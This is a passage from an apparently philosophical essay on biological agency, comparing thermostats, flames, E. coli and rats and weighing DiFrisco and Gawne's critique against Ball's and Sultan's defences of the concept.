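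*E. coli* compares the concentration around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier, but there is no clear sign that it predicts the results of swimming or tumbling before doing either. The briefly trained rat does seem to use what it knows about results. The overtrained rat does not, but it still guides its paws to the lever, and it would be odd to deny that it acts. A heating controller raises the opposite problem, because it can use a weather forecast to compare schedules for the next 24 hours and so predict much further ahead than any bacterium. The time span of predictions is a reasonable measure of planning, but it would be a strange measure of agency.

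### Four systems compared

The table applies these conditions to an ordinary thermostat, a candle flame, *E. coli* and a rat pressing a lever. Some of the verdicts are debatable.

| Condition | Thermostat | Flame | Bacterium | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity criterion | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance by the system itself | Doubtful | No | Probably | Yes |
| Production of its own parts | No | Very little | Yes | Yes |
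| Response to opportunities | Only in a thin sense | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistakes that matter to the system | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nested goals and alternatives after failure | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Prediction of what each action would bring | No | No | Probably not | Yes, except in habits |

The thermostat fails because its existence does not depend on the adjustments it makes, and the flame fails because it does little to adjust the activity it depends on. A bacterium adjusts its activity and depends on those adjustments to exist, which is a good reason to treat it differently from either. Whether it is an agent depends on whether agency also requires alternatives after failure or predictions about different actions. Anyone who thinks all organisms are agents has to give those two conditions less weight.

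Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, describes Okasha's scale of agency concepts. At the bottom, an agent is any source of action whose motive force is internal. At the top, an agent's activity must express a prior mental intention. Concepts that involve norms fall in between. *Mind Everywhere* defines an agent undemandingly, as a system with the capacity to promote its goals. This makes purpose very nearly enough for agency, and the thermostat would qualify if keeping the room warm is its goal. But the definition does not distinguish the spider's walking from the pupil's widening, so it leaves Frankfurt's problem unsolved.

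### Ordinary mechanism or covert psychology?

DiFrisco and Gawne think biology does not need a general concept of agency. They mainly criticize the claim by Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Walsh in 2022 that organisms take part in their own development, maintenance and function in ways that studying their components cannot fully explain. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that if an organism's agency consists of feedback mechanisms that natural selection has shaped, biologists already study it under other names. If it is something more, they argue, it is a psychological notion that applies only to humans and perhaps some other animals with complex nervous systems.

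They give the example of a healing wound. Explaining the healing by the body's goal of healing is uninformative, because nobody can add or remove the goal and see what changes. The goal does not predict when healing will fail either, whereas signalling molecules and the feedback between them can help explain both healing and its failures. They also doubt that the organism *as a whole* can cause what its parts do. An experimenter can alter a protein or a cell's temperature, but cannot alter the whole while leaving every part and property alone, so the claim cannot be tested.

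Some biologists say that *E. coli* makes a decision when it switches from glucose to lactose. DiFrisco and Gawne instead describe the bacterium as a system with more than one stable state, and point out that convection cells also switch between stable patterns. This is a good objection to calling every switch a choice, but the two switches differ. The bacterium changes its enzymes as the available sugar requires, while nothing suggests that the convection cell's new pattern achieves an outcome that the old one would have missed.

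The critique also includes an objection to defining goals by persistence and plasticity. Multicellular organisms tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but death is not their goal. Sommerhoff's definition does not count death as a goal, because an organism whose responses were all mismatched would die too, probably sooner.

DiFrisco and Gawne go too far when they equate biological goal-directedness with adaptation. Ashby's examples show that the two can occur separately. The tortoise's shell is an adaptation, but it does not adjust to anything, whereas a fencer's parries are well adjusted but not inherited. Selection can explain why an organism has a capacity, but it is not the capacity itself.

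Philip Ball's main argument in *A response to 'Biological agency'* is similar. He says the critics make a category error by treating agency as a rival explanation when it is a phenomenon that needs explaining. Photosynthesis is no less real because it consists of light absorption and electron transfers, and hunger is not the same thing as adaptation just because it is adaptive. We can know that foxes evolved to chase hares without being able to predict which way a hare will turn, or when a fox will decide that the chase isn't worth the effort. Ball wants a theory of how organisms combine information and settle conflicts between goals. He agrees that some advocates of agency have claimed too much.

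Ball is right that having a mechanism does not make something unreal. But his comparison with photosynthesis does less to answer the critics' final challenge, which is to show what research the concept of agency makes possible. Biologists can measure how much light a leaf absorbs and how much oxygen it releases, but they have no comparable measurements for agency in general. Henry Potter, who wants to make agency a scientific concept, told Quanta Magazine that the main task is to develop indicators for its different dimensions.

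One of Ball's examples shows why some test is necessary. He treats a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, as pursuing its host through feedback between sensing and movement. But phages cannot swim, and they drift until they bump into a bacterium. Their paths are not matched to the bacterium's position, so by the capacity criterion they are not pursuing it. DiFrisco and Gawne had warned about this sort of mistake, citing a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which viewers see moving triangles chase and bully one another. Ball replies that the viewers correctly detect agency but put it in the wrong place, since it belongs to the film's makers. That is a fair point about the film, but it does not apply to the phage, because nobody planned its movements.

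In July 2026 Quanta Magazine reported new statements from both sides. DiFrisco said that "agency" gets its meaning from the way people talk about intentions, beliefs and freedom, and that it is unclear how to apply the word where those are absent. Sultan answered that the agency she has in mind is a physical result of natural processes and involves neither conscious desire nor intentionality. She also considers it a testable hypothesis that such agency is widespread. This answers the charge of covert psychology well, but it leaves her with the other half of the dilemma. Okasha pressed that half in the same article when he said that agency often seems "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity.

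### Which claim each argument supports

The claim that *E. coli* is purposive survives the critique fairly well. The bacterium's swimming suits the distribution of food, and its enzymes suit the available sugar. A mechanism explains how this happens, and natural selection explains why the bacterium has that mechanism. Neither explanation contradicts the claim, just as a circuit diagram does not show that a thermostat has no goal. The serious objection, which DiFrisco and Gawne take from Okasha, is that behaviour may fit several goals equally well.

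Their doubts about whole organisms as causes bear on agency, but it may be possible to test for agency without altering the whole organism at once. If a system guides its own movements to the extent that many of the things it registers can affect them, experimenters can vary those things separately and in combination. *E. coli* adjusts its swimming to sugars, amino acids, oxygen, acidity and temperature, and much of this information passes through shared signalling proteins. Far more things affect its swimming than affect a thermostat's switch, but far fewer than affect a spider's walk. Self-maintenance also bears on agency because it helps to identify the system whose guidance is in question. Neither self-maintenance nor this kind of guidance would show that the bacterium thinks.

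One of the critics' best arguments against bacterial minds is about evolution. Some biologists attribute a little cognition to bacteria to avoid a sudden leap to human thought. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that birds also evolved flight gradually, yet nobody says their wingless ancestors could fly a little. This is a good reason not to infer bacterial minds from human ones, but it doesn't count against bacterial purposes, for which there is direct evidence. Ball can accept this argument, since he quotes Michael Levin and Daniel Dennett's view that agents "need not have minds".

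Awareness is a separate question, even for creatures with minds. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) argues that an agent performs some purposive actions because it is aware of reasons for them, and others without any such awareness. DiFrisco sets a stricter standard for goals, telling Quanta Magazine that the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless they can report on their mental states. This standard is too strict, at least as a test of whether an animal represents a goal, because the devaluation experiments showed which pellets rats were pressing for even though rats cannot report their mental states.
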